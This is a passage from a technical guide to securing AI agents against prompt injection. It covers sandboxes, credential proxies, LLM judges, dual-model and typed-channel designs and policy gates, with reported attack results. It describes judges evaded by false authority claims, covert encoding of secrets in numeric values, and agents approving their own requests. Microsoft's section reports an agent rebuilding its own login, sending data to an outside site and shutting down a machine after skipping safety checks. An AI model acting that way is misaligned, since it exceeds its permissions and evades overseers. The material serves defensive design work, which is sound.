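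OpenAI also describes a harm that these defaults allow. The agent may alter a software package in the workspace, and the user's editor may later run that package without a sandbox. The defaults permit the write, and the damage happens later in the editor, which the sandbox doesn't cover. Anyone drawing a boundary around a layer therefore has to ask which outside programs will later execute or trust the files that layer produces.

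Network limits have a comparable gap. GitLab, which runs a software development platform, points out that every service on an allowlist extends what an agent can reach, because an agent that takes over the service can use its connections. GitLab's sandbox also has an unsafe default. If the sandbox cannot start, the agent's job runs anyway, with no protection and only a warning in the log. Since version 19.6, administrators have been able to make such jobs fail instead, but this cannot guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own software images.

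Credentials need separate treatment because many tasks require the agent to log in. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares ways to supply them. Placing an access token inside the sandbox is simple but insecure, since the agent may leak it. It is safer to give the agent a token that only proves its identity, which it then exchanges for short-lived access, but many services do not accept such tokens. Cloudflare's own product uses a proxy outside the sandbox that intercepts each request to a given site and adds the secret, so the agent can use the account without seeing it.

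A proxy prevents theft of the credential but not its misuse. If the payment layer's proxy adds the bank password to every request sent to the bank, a misled model can still order the wrong payment, so the proxy also has to check what each request would do.

### A test of four checks around an agent

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, combined a sandbox with other safeguards and measured the result. Ge calls the four parts of the architecture layers, but unlike the layers of ACE they are checks around an agent:

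1. A sandbox confines the code that the agent runs.
2. A second language model, the judge, compares each proposed tool call with the original task and either allows or blocks it.
3. Agents that work together carry short-lived tokens limited to the current subtask, and software verifies the origin and format of their messages.
4. A log that permits only additions records every call.

Most of the testing concerned the judge. Ge assembled 1,081 tool calls, each paired with a task. Of these, 504 were harmless, 457 came from prompt injection or poisoned documents, and 120 came from malicious plugins, add-ons that do their advertised job but also something harmful. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated the samples in Chinese and translated them into English. Ge checked about a tenth of them by hand.

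Ge tested each of five models as the judge and calculated how some of them would perform in pairs. The table leaves out the plugin samples and gives the Chinese result before the English.

| Judge | Malicious calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95.8% / 94.3% | 27.5% / 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% / 97.8% | 37.5% / 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% / 95.0% | 34.1% / 23.7% |
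| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2% / 98.5% | 9.7% / 20.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% / 95.4% | 3.2% / 12.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with GPT-4o-mini reviewing its blocks | 91.9% / 92.6% | 1.9% / 6.7% |

The false alarms are a bigger problem than they look, because real attacks are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 tool calls are malicious and GPT-4o-mini performs as it did in Chinese. It would block 93 of the 100 malicious calls, but also about 317 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 22.7% of its blocks would be correct. A clerk reviewing the blocked calls may well start approving them without looking.

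Malicious plugins were harder to catch because a call that mostly does what the user asked looks consistent with the task. Excluding judges that blocked most plugins, the judges stopped 75% to 94% of the malicious ones.

Ge then ran 100 of the English samples, half of them malicious, through all four checks. The system blocked 48 of the 50 malicious calls and 8 of the 50 harmless ones. The judge made all of these blocks, and the other three checks did not stop the two malicious calls it missed. Those three checks added only about 18 milliseconds to a typical delay of 980, but the experiment provides no evidence of how much protection they add.

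The judge's results probably overstate its reliability, because Ge assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the judge and does not adapt to it. When Ge wrote 30 samples to evade detection, GPT-4o-mini blocked only 50% of them, and the two Qwen models tested blocked 63%. False claims of authority worked best. Thirty samples are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop is large. It is also unsurprising, because the judge is a language model and the attacker can influence the text it reads. Ge concludes that the judge should not be the sole gatekeeper and that the sandbox should provide containment that is always active.

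Ge also inspected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as it stood in March 2026. Its sandbox was optional and off by default. Plugins declared their own permissions, and nothing independently checked that they stayed within them. A compromised agent could have rewritten its own logs.

### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft has applied similar ideas to Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in live cloud services. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), the Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe four incidents, none involving an attacker, that led the company to rebuild the agent.

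| What the agent did | What made it possible | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|
| When its access token expired, it rebuilt the login process from the source code of its own control software, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new credentials | The agent could read the files of the software that controlled it | A separate virtual machine for the agent's code, with credentials kept outside |
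| Lacking a tool to read images, it sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition website | Nothing limited outgoing traffic | A block on outgoing connections unless a rule permits them |
| It found a customer's password, quoted it in a report and stored it in memory with a note never to use it | Tool results entered the model's context unfiltered | Removal of secrets from tool results, still an internal pilot |
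| It shut down a virtual machine although it had completed only three of five required safety checks | The action took a path that the approval policy did not cover | Human approval for every change, with a more selective system under development |

The screenshot incident confirms that reading and sending are hard to separate. The agent only needed to read the picture, but it did so by sending it to a third party. The shutdown shows the limits of isolation, because the agent was authorized to shut down machines but did so at the wrong time.

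In the new design, the model's reasoning and the control software stay in what Microsoft calls the trusted runtime. The code the model writes and most of its tools run in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Microsoft's *security overview* adds that the runtime and the virtual machine communicate only through structured requests, that every tool call starts a new process, and that separate services manage credentials and outgoing traffic.

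A program in the virtual machine that needs to log in receives a placeholder credential that is useless by itself. A proxy outside the machine replaces it with a real, short-lived credential. The proxy does this only once, for the tool call the placeholder was issued for, and only if the destination and operation are the approved ones. A placeholder issued for adding code to one branch of a repository won't work for another repository or for changing who has access. Checking the operation as well as the destination addresses much of the concern about misuse.

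The agent may currently read freely, but it needs a person's approval to change anything and may not delete. Microsoft finds this rule safe but too crude, since restarting a test machine needs the same approval as restarting a critical database. It is building a guard, separate from the agent's own reasoning, that rates each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the supporting evidence is. Low-risk actions would then go ahead without a person's approval. Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of the design.

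Several people may share one agent, so the caller's role also determines which tools, memories and credentials are available in a session. The agent can have fewer rights than the caller but never more. Otherwise, a junior employee could use the agent to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves, or plant something in its memory that later affects an administrator's session.

Microsoft describes what can go wrong and how it responded, but gives no measurements of how well the response works. Its engineers report recently closing two more gaps: an action blocked through one tool was still possible through another, and an external tool server could expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it.

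The engineers say that the system blocks outgoing traffic by default, but Microsoft's *network integration* page lists "Unrestricted" as the default mode, and Microsoft's *Network Controls* page explains that an agent in this mode can reach any address on the internet. The statements may refer to different versions or parts of the product, so an operator needs to check the actual setting. According to Microsoft's *network requirements* page, the trusted runtime also makes outgoing calls of its own, through built-in tools and some connectors. If a customer routes the agent's traffic through a private network to control it, only traffic from the virtual machine takes that route, and the runtime's own calls bypass it.

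### Rights for the accounts assistant

Each layer of the accounts assistant can now have its own rights. In the following design, models plan the work and read the mail, while ordinary software handles all contact with the outside world.

| Layer | Reads | May change | Outside connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning layer (model) | The clerk's requests; the payment layer's status codes | Its own plan | None |
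| Mail layer (model) | One email and its attachments at a time | The record of that invoice | None |
| Payment layer (software) | The plan, invoice records, supplier file, list of disputed invoices and bank balance | The ledger; payment orders to suppliers on file | None, except through the gateway |
| Gateway (software) | Incoming mail; payment orders | The log | The mail server and the bank |

The gateway holds the passwords for the mailbox and the bank. It fetches the mail itself, so the mail layer needs no network access and cannot choose an address to contact. It accepts payment orders only from the payment layer and refuses any other kind of request to the bank. Only the company's staff may edit the supplier file, the list of disputed invoices and the configuration of the sandbox. Each email gets a fresh call to the model, so a hostile message cannot influence how the mail layer reads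 the next one.

If the forged invoice with the new account number arrives again, it may completely mislead the mail layer, but that layer can only write a false invoice record. The payment layer ignores any account number in the record and uses the one in the supplier file, so the money cannot go to the stranger's account. The bank balance also stays private, provided the payment layer builds the payment reference only from the invoice record, because then nothing that reads the balance chooses the reference's wording.

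The same limits apply if the planning model is misaligned. It can leave bills unpaid or request payments in a strange order, but the payment layer rejects any request to pay a disputed invoice. This protection depends on staff keeping the list of disputes up to date.

Even a supplier that really has changed banks must wait until an employee confirms the new details and updates the file. The invoice amount also remains a weak point. Unless the company keeps purchase orders that the software can compare with the invoice record, a clerk has to consult the original invoice and approve each amount.

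The planning layer is the best protected of the four against outsiders because it never reads an email. It can still plan for "pay today's invoices", since the plan is the same whatever the emails contain. But if the clerk writes "do whatever the supplier asks in her last email", the planning layer can't make a plan without some information about the email's contents.

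## Splitting the part that reads from the part that acts

A planner can use an email without reading it if ordinary software carries the contents for it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an agent that does this with two models and a controller. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and designers should assume that an attacker may take it over at any moment. The controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores the results and passes messages between the user and the two models.

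The controller must never pass free text from the quarantined model to the privileged model. A hostile email can get the quarantined model to repeat the attacker's instructions, so that model's output is as suspect as the email. For the same reason, Willison warns against chains of models in which each one reads the previous one's output.

### Paying an amount the planner cannot see

Suppose the clerk asks the accounts assistant to pay the latest invoice from Marsh Printing, a supplier on file. Under the dual-model pattern, the payment goes as follows:

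1. The controller passes the clerk's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model requests the latest email from Marsh Printing. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1 and tells the model only that VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model writes a task for the quarantined model: find the amount due in VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the text of the email and sends the task.
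4. The quarantined model returns an amount. The controller stores it as VAR2 and reports that the task is finished.
5. The privileged model looks up the supplier's account number in the company's own file, then produces a payment call with that account and VAR2 as the amount.
6. The controller replaces VAR2 with the stored amount and sends the order to the bank.

The privileged model received the clerk's request, an account number from a trusted file and two names. It chose its actions without any instructions from the email in its context, so those instructions could not add a payment or redirect this one.

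An attacker could still change the amount. If the email lists the bill as £9,400 when the company owes £940, the controller pays £9,400. If a careless designer had the privileged model take the account number from the email too, the forged invoice with the new account would also succeed. Willison acknowledged in 2025 that his pattern had a flaw. CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, addresses it by also checking where each piece of data may go.

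The privileged model can pass VAR2 along but can't read it, so it can't use the amount to decide what to do next. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories, such as "invoice", "reminder" and "other". The controller can then check that the answer is one of those words and pass it on. A hostile email may still cause the wrong choice, but it can't add a category.

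The clerk is exposed too. When the clerk asks for a summary, the privileged model tells the controller to display a variable containing text a stranger may have influenced. The text might say that Marsh Printing has changed banks and ask the clerk to update the supplier file. It might also contain a link or image whose web address carries private data to an attacker, so Willison would allow only addresses on an approved list.

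Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the protection. He proposed it anyway because he expected the usual alternative, asking the user to approve every action, to fail once users began clicking "OK" out of habit.

### Prompt Flow Integrity

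Kim and colleagues built a more elaborate version called Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI). A trusted agent plans the work and receives untrusted data only as identifiers, similar to VAR1. When it needs something from that data, it starts an untrusted agent with a fresh context, hands over the data and specifies the form of the answer, such as a date and a place. The answer also comes back as identifiers.

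PFI's untrusted agent may have some tools, unlike Willison's quarantined model. PFI controls these tools through access tokens, which online services already use to decide what a program may do. The trusted agent's token carries all the user's rights, while the untrusted agent's carries none by default. A developer can extend the untrusted agent's token to harmless operations such as a web search or reading a public folder.

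PFI also tracks where untrusted data ends up. It alerts the user if an identifier appears in the final answer or in the arguments of an operation that the untrusted agent could not have performed itself. The alert shows the value, its source and its destination. If the accounts assistant ran on PFI, the clerk would see that the £9,400 came from an email and was about to go into a payment.

Some requests require the agent to follow outside instructions, as when the clerk writes "do whatever the supplier asks in her last email". PFI permits this if the trusted agent requests it and the user approves the text. The text then enters the trusted agent's context unchanged, where it can influence how the agent uses any of its privileges. This is endorsement, the deliberate marking of untrusted data as trusted, and its safety depends on the user's judgement.

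Kim and colleagues tested PFI on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and on the part of AgentBench that has agents manage files through a shell. They added attacks that supply false data without giving any instruction. Across four models from 2024, attackers succeeded against an ordinary agent in 39% to 81% of AgentDojo tasks and 95% to 100% of the file tasks, but never succeeded against PFI.

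However, the figure of zero depends on counting every alert as a failed attack, because the user may refuse. PFI raised an average of 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked about every tool call. At that rate, a clerk who handles forty invoices a day would still see about sixty alerts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may lack the expertise to decide or may approve requests for convenience.

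PFI also completed fewer tasks. It finished 61.9% of the AgentDojo tasks and 68.4% of the file tasks, compared with 81.4% and 89.5% for the ordinary agent. In about three-quarters of the 108 failures that Kim and colleagues examined, the trusted agent mishandled data it couldn't see, usually by using an identifier incorrectly. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes. PFI took 63% longer on AgentDojo and used 91% more tokens, and it roughly tripled both time and tokens on the file tasks.

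Kim and colleagues measured what PFI adds to hiding untrusted data behind names by switching off its alerts and its route for approved instructions. This left a system close to the dual-model pattern, which completed only 40.2% of AgentDojo tasks, and 10.5% of the file tasks, without falling to an attack. It had no defence against false data and could not do tasks whose next step depended on something it had just read.

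### The OpenClaw experiment

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tried a much simpler split on the open-source agent OpenClaw. A reader agent could read email and store a summary, but had no tool for sending mail. A separate actor agent could retrieve the summary and send mail without access to the original message. The actor did read the text of the summary, which Willison's rule forbids.

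Cheng and Tsao took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which contestants wrote emails to trick a mail assistant into sending an unauthorised message. Filtering the 461,640 submissions and removing duplicates left 22,899 attacks that had worked in the challenge's first phase. Cheng and Tsao ran all of these against a single OpenClaw agent using GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, which resisted 97.2% of them. They then tested the 649 that succeeded under four conditions, which varied the number of agents and whether the summary had to be in JSON, a format with named fields such as sender, subject and action items.

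| Condition | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, JSON summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free-form summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, JSON summary | 0 | 0% |

Isolation alone stopped 647 attacks and the JSON format alone stopped 557. Adding the format to isolation stopped the two attacks that remained, but chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the experiment cannot establish that the format adds anything to isolation.

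The two defences, each used alone, differed most when attackers tried to steal budget figures. A single agent writing JSON leaked the figures in 49 of 173 attacks (28.3%), because it still had access to the sending tool while it read the hostile email. Neither two-agent version leaked any.

The reader's lack of a tool can't explain the whole result, since the actor could still send mail and the summary could mislead it. In the full two-agent version, 63.7% of summaries contained some of the injected content. Cheng and Tsao also wrote a filter that searched the summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and familiar attack phrases, but it only recorded what it found and blocked nothing. They argue that the summary removes the persuasive framing that makes a model act. Another possible reason is that the contestants had written their emails to fool a different system. An attacker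 who knows about the split would write an email designed to survive summarising, and Cheng and Tsao tested no such attacks.

Selecting the 649 attacks also makes the defences look somewhat more effective than they are. Every attack in the set had worked once against the single agent, but models vary from run to run, so some would probably have failed a second time even with no defence. The experiment did not measure useful work either. The assistant's legitimate job was to summarise mail, which never requires it to send a message based on what it has read. The accounts assistant has to act on its mail, so it needs a richer channel between reader and actor, which would give an attacker more to exploit.

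### Planner, gate, executor and auditor

A planner with clean input can still have the wrong goal, so designers can also divide an agent by what each part may authorise. This follows the old accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applied the rule to agents that control a computer.

A planner drafts an action, preferably as a structured request that names an operation from a fixed list and gives exact file locations and typed arguments. A policy gate, which is ordinary software, compares the request with written rules and allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. If nobody answers in time, the request lapses. An executor runs only what the gate or that person has approved. An auditor periodically reviews the log of requests, decisions and results and reports anything unresolved.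 The planner cannot alter the gate, the rules or the log. Jing's implementation has 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, so a person can read all of it, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

Each approval covers one exact action and can be used only once. When the gate approves a file for execution, it records a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The executor computes the digest again just before running the file and does not run it if the two digests differ. It then marks the approval as used.

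Jing added both restrictions after tests showed they were needed. An early version tied the approval to a description of the action, so an agent could get one file approved and then substitute another. In a test, two of seven such substitutions deleted a decoy file, and after the repair none ran. Another version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval. Making approvals single-use raised that to 100%.

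In the accounts assistant, the planner might propose paying £940 to Marsh Printing for invoice 318. The gate would check that the supplier is on file, the invoice is neither disputed nor already paid, and the amount is below the limit for automatic payment. For a larger sum, it would require the clerk's approval, which would cover only that supplier, amount and invoice. The approval would work only once, so an agent that retried the payment after a network fault could not use it to make the double payment that Li and colleagues warned about.

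This protection does not depend on where the idea for an action came from. As Jing points out, an agent with a legitimate goal may still try to delete a protected file or reuse an earlier approval, and nothing in its input would look unusual. If a misaligned planner tried to pay the disputed invoices, the dual-model pattern would carry out its plan, and PFI would raise no alert if all the payment data came from trusted files. The gate would block the payment because it checks the list of disputes.

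Jing tested the design on 313 cases. The main measurement used 117 attempts to get a dangerous operation past the controls by expressing it in an unusual form. Jing also used 54 harmless tasks to measure how much legitimate work the controls blocked.

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
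| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Much of the last improvement came from the sandbox, which can restrict what a command does no matter how the agent words it. The sandbox also caused all the refusals of harmless tasks. The gate allowed access to files in a temporary folder, but the sandbox did not, so the agent got permission for some tasks that it then could not perform. An operator could avoid many of these failures by giving both controls the same list of folders.

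The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 relevant attacks against the real sandbox, five had an effect (7.6%), but none of them was among the five that the simulation had predicted. One deleted a file outside the workspace because the sandbox restricted deletions on only one of the computer's storage volumes. The final version also had a "false allow" rate of 23.0%, but Jing counted a request as allowed whenever the gate referred it to a person. Jing wrote both the system and the benchmark, and ran them on a single Windows machine.

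Jing also checked whether an instruction could replace the gate. Three models received a prompt requiring explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 cases five times. Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% of the disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, while between them they held up only one harmless case in ninety. These figures again count a request for approval as permission, on the pessimistic assumption that an agent may end up approving itself, so the models would do better if an attentive person reviewed the requests. The cases also differed from those in the main test. Even so, the models gave the same answer in all five runs of a case only 49% to 71% of the time, which makes a prompt a poor way to enforce a rule about payments.

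The pessimistic assumption has some basis. Jing cites an industry analysis that warns that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. If the planner and the gate are both language models that exchange free text, the planner may persuade the gate. The auditor has a different weakness, because it depends on a complete log. Jing's first version lost 9.66% of the records when two programs wrote to the log at once and 31.32% when eight did. Adding a file lock stopped the losses.

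### Which tasks each split suits

The table compares the designs on requests the clerk might make. The last one assumes a misaligned planner whose goal is to pay disputed invoices.

| Request | Dual-model pattern | PFI | Policy gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise today's mail" | Works, but the clerk reads untrusted text | Works after an alert | Works, with no protection against a misleading summary |
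| "Pay the latest Marsh invoice" | Works, but a false amount passes | Works if the clerk approves the amount | Works, but a false amount below the limit passes |
| "Pay early if Marsh offers a discount" | Works if the quarantined model may answer only yes or no | Works if the clerk approves the text | Works, but the offer may be false |
| "Do what Marsh asks in her last email" | Fails | Works if the clerk approves the text | Allows anything the rules permit |
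| "Clear the overdue list" | Pays the disputed invoices | Pays them without an alert if the data is trusted | Refuses, if the list of disputes is current |

Hiding data from the planner suits tasks whose steps can be planned in advance. It fails when each step depends on the last result, as in repairing a program, where the agent has to read an error message before it can choose what to change. If the message may contain text from outside, a strict dual-model agent cannot show it to the planner. PFI can show it, but only by asking the user to confirm that the message can be trusted.

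A gate lets the planner read anything, so it handles changing plans well. It works best where someone can list the permitted actions and the conditions for each, as with payments. It is less effective for an agent that writes its own commands, as Jing's result for rules on command text shows. A gate also can't detect a wrong action that its rules permit, so it will approve a payment to a supplier on file who overcharges by £50.

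*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) covers ten example agents, from simple operating-system assistants to software engineering agents, and makes different design decisions for each. The accounts assistant needs both kinds of split, with a planner that doesn't read email and a payment layer that checks each payment.

### What products had adopted by late 2026

In a 2026 SC Media article, a Sophos practitioner wrote that no mainstream agent software had adopted the dual-model pattern or CaMeL, naming Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot agent among the examples. That seems right for the complete patterns. But according to the vendors' documentation, several products separate proposing an action from approving or performing it, although the model that plans the work still reads untrusted text.

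In Google's Chrome browser, the agent's planning model reads web pages and proposes each click or entry. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which can veto any action that doesn't serve the user's goal. The dual-model pattern partly inspired the critic, but Chrome reverses the roles, so the model exposed to web pages writes the plan and the model with clean input reviews it. The critic sees only a description of the proposed action, which Parker says prevents a web page from poisoning it directly. A page could still influence the critic if the planner copies the page's words into that description.

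Chrome also limits which websites the agent may use for a task. The design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, but the first version tracked only the second list. Parker writes that the agent will "try to pause" before purchases and other sensitive steps. By August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) said that explicit human approval was required before any high-stakes action. Neither source gives a measured success rate for attacks on the critic.

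GitHub comes closer to Jing's arrangement. Its Agentic Workflows let an agent carry out recurring jobs on a software project, and GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the design separates the agent's open-ended writing from controlled execution. The agent has read-only permissions, so even a fully compromised agent cannot write to the project directly. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, it requests changes, such as a new comment or a code contribution, in a structured form, and separate jobs with write permission perform the requests that the configuration allows. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a scan between the two stages, which uses an AI model by default. Some configurations publish or merge the agent's output automatically, and the protection then depends on the scan and the configured rules.

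Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces the mode as the default for most individual and team plans and reports that it caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's own tests. Anthropic's *Permission modes* notes that some actions skip the review. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*, the reviewing model is deliberately not shown tool results, so instructions in a hostile file can't reach it directly, and the system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic explains that a separate check scans tool results for injected instructions before the main model reads them. The main model still reads those results and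 holds the tools, so the reviewer only filters its actions, and the reviewer is itself a language model.

OpenClaw leaves the split to its users. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* recommends a reader agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, that summarises untrusted content for the main agent, much as in the experiment by Cheng and Tsao. It also warns that starting a separate session for each incoming email isolates the conversation but does not change the agent's tools or permissions. Agents can message each other by default, and unless the user lists permitted pairs, any agent may contact any other. The reader may therefore contact an agent that has the tools the reader was meant to lack.

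## Restricting what may pass between the parts

The planner can carry out "pay early if Marsh offers a discount" only if it learns whether the email contains an offer. The mail layer could write the planner a summary, but free text also lets an attacker's instructions through. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Twin Agent*, using a bug-fixing agent whose reading part sends short messages to its acting part. They added a line to each bug report telling the reading part to copy out a given text, and it passed that text on every time.

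A split therefore needs a rule about the form of messages as well as a rule about tools. If the mail layer may send only numbers, dates, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, its messages cannot contain an instruction. Naming the fields is not enough, because even one free-text field, such as "action items", can hold an injected instruction. In the OpenClaw experiment, most of the JSON summaries still contained injected content. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to connect the steps of an agent through fixed schemas, required field names and enums (fields limited to a fixed list of values).

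### Type-directed privilege separation

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turned this rule into a general method. Its quarantined agent may return integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. It may also combine these in records and short lists, which need a maximum length because a long run of integers could encode text. Free text can still pass as a variable that the privileged agent cannot read, as in Willison's pattern. FIDES, a system that labels data, makes a similar exception for data with few possible values.

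Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with and without the restriction. The figures come from the paper's 2026 revision.

| Agent and model | What the privileged agent receives from the quarantined one | Tasks completed, without and with the restriction | Attack success rate, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | Two scores for each review | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0% |
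| Calendar (GPT-4o) | Time slots from a fixed list | 90.0% / 91.0% | 63.0% / 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | The kind of bug, the size of the fix and the suspicious lines of code | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0% |

The shopping agent looks for products in a simulated store, and the attacker hides text in a review to steer it away from the right one. The quarantined agent gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent sees the median scores and the number of reviews, so one dishonest review among many has little effect. But the privileged agent still reads the rest of the page, including the product description. The zero therefore applies only to attacks in reviews, and a dishonest seller could still attack the privileged agent directly through the description.

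The calendar agent arranges meetings by email with someone who may ask for the user's private appointments. In the restricted version, the quarantined agent reduces the correspondence to a list of suggested times, and the privileged agent either proposes other times or books the meeting. The other person's description of the meeting goes into the calendar as a variable that the privileged agent can't read. But the privileged agent also reads the calendar, so if old entries are treated as trusted in a later session, it will read that description directly. A test that scores each email exchange separately would miss this.

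The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often with these restrictions. Its quarantined agent reads the bug report, chooses one of about fifty categories of bug and lists suspicious regions of code by file number and line number. A planner that has not seen the report then writes three possible plans. A quarantined judge that has seen the report picks the best plan and returns only its number. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the importance of natural language in real bug reports. A report often explains what the program should have done, which line numbers cannot convey.

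The zeros in the table are less informative than the task results. If the software enforces the types, an injected command cannot reach the privileged agent as text, so the tests mainly confirm that the software worked.

### How much a message can carry

A message with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this bound to a checkpoint that converts whatever a model writes into one of a fixed set of values, so the length of the original text makes no difference. *ChannelGuard* (2026) proves that a gate with three outcomes (pass, compress or block) reveals at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits about the text it examines. Any text the gate forwards is a separate channel and can carry more.

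| Message | Possible values | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A choice among eight | 8 | 3 bits |
| A day of the year | 365 | About 8.5 bits |
| An amount up to £10,000, in pence | 1,000,000 | About 19.9 bits |
| 200 printable characters | 95²⁰⁰ | About 1,300 bits |

The bounds for separate fields add up. Suppose an invoice record contains one of 40 suppliers (5.3 bits), an amount up to £10,000, a due date within the year and one of eight document types. The record can carry about 37 bits, less than six characters of ordinary text. Forty such records could carry nearly 1,500 bits, more than the 200-character message, if one attacker controlled them all and the acting layer kept them all in its context. Processing each invoice in a fresh context prevents this accumulation.

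An integer of unlimited size can encode a text of any length, so "integer" is a safe type only with a minimum and a maximum. The acting model would have to decode the number to follow a hidden instruction, which it is unlikely to do unprompted, but a designer who sets a range does not need to rely on that.

The quarantined model's answer can also leak secrets contained in the question. Jacob and colleagues do not restrict what the privileged agent sends to the quarantined one, because the quarantined agent cannot choose actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses this kind of split mathematically and assumes that the attacker determines the quarantined model's answer, which may depend on everything in the question. Suppose the payment layer sends the bank balance along with an invoice and asks whether the company can afford to pay. A hijacked quarantined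 model could report the amount due as £940.73, using the 73 pence to tell a dishonest supplier that the balance is about £73,000. The quarantined model should therefore receive only the secrets its task requires.

Capacity doesn't measure harm, however. A single bit is enough to approve a ruinous payment if the acting layer treats "yes" as approval.

### False values of a valid type

A £9,400 bill from Marsh Printing for a £940 job still passes, because £9,400 is a valid amount. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls such deception "judgment manipulation" and distinguishes it from attacks in which the agent mistakes data for a command. Jacob and colleagues do not aim to stop misinformation, and they list it as a limitation of their method.

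The simplest defence is a range check. If Marsh's bills have always been between £500 and £1,500, the software could refuse anything above £2,000. This stops the £9,400 bill, but a bill of £1,990 for the same job still passes, and the company overpays by £1,050. A lower limit reduces that loss but makes more genuine bills wait for a clerk. Somebody also has to set a range for each supplier and revise it when prices change.

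A second source can catch a false value inside the range. A clerk could phone Marsh on the number in the supplier file, or the software could fetch the bill from Marsh's own billing site. The phone call takes staff time, while fetching the bill requires another connection and brings in more outside data to check. The second source must also be independent of the first, so a second model reading the same email does not count. If the supplier itself is dishonest, its billing site will show the same inflated figure.

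Looking the value up in trusted records gives the strongest protection, but those records have to exist before the invoice arrives. Staff would need to enter a purchase order for every job and prevent the mail layer from accessing the orders. Even then, a bill for an emergency repair may have no matching order.

Where an order does exist, the payment layer can take the amount from it and let the mail layer report only which order the invoice concerns. With 16 open orders from Marsh, that choice carries 4 bits of information. A false choice can cause the company to pay a real order early, for instance before the goods arrive, but not to pay an amount that isn't on an order. This arrangement is less flexible, since even a legitimate delivery charge has to wait until someone amends the order.

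### Choosing a message format

A designer can start from the decisions the acting layer has to make and list the facts that would change each one. The planner's decision about whether to pay Marsh early depends on whether there is an offer and, if so, on its percentage and deadline. The planner does not need the supplier's reasons or the wording of the offer.

Each fact should then take the narrowest form that still supports the decision. A reference to a trusted record is usually safest, followed by a choice from a fixed list and then a number within a set range. But a reference is only as safe as the record it points to. The file numbers in the bug-fixing experiment point into a code repository that the design treats as trusted. If outsiders can add text to that repository, a file number could lead the privileged agent to an injected instruction.

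Names are hard to restrict because no list can contain every hotel or company. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) replaces each name with an identifier such as "hotel_1" and restores the original when the agent replies to the outside party.

Ordinary software should check every field. In the design by Abdelnabi and colleagues, a language model converts messages from other companies' agents into fields, and a conventional program then removes anything the specification does not permit. The program checks types, ranges and listed values, so an error by the converter cannot introduce a new kind of message. This firewall and a second one, which makes the user's personal data less specific, together reduced the success rate of security attacks on GPT-5 from 60% to 3% in simulated travel, property and insurance negotiations.

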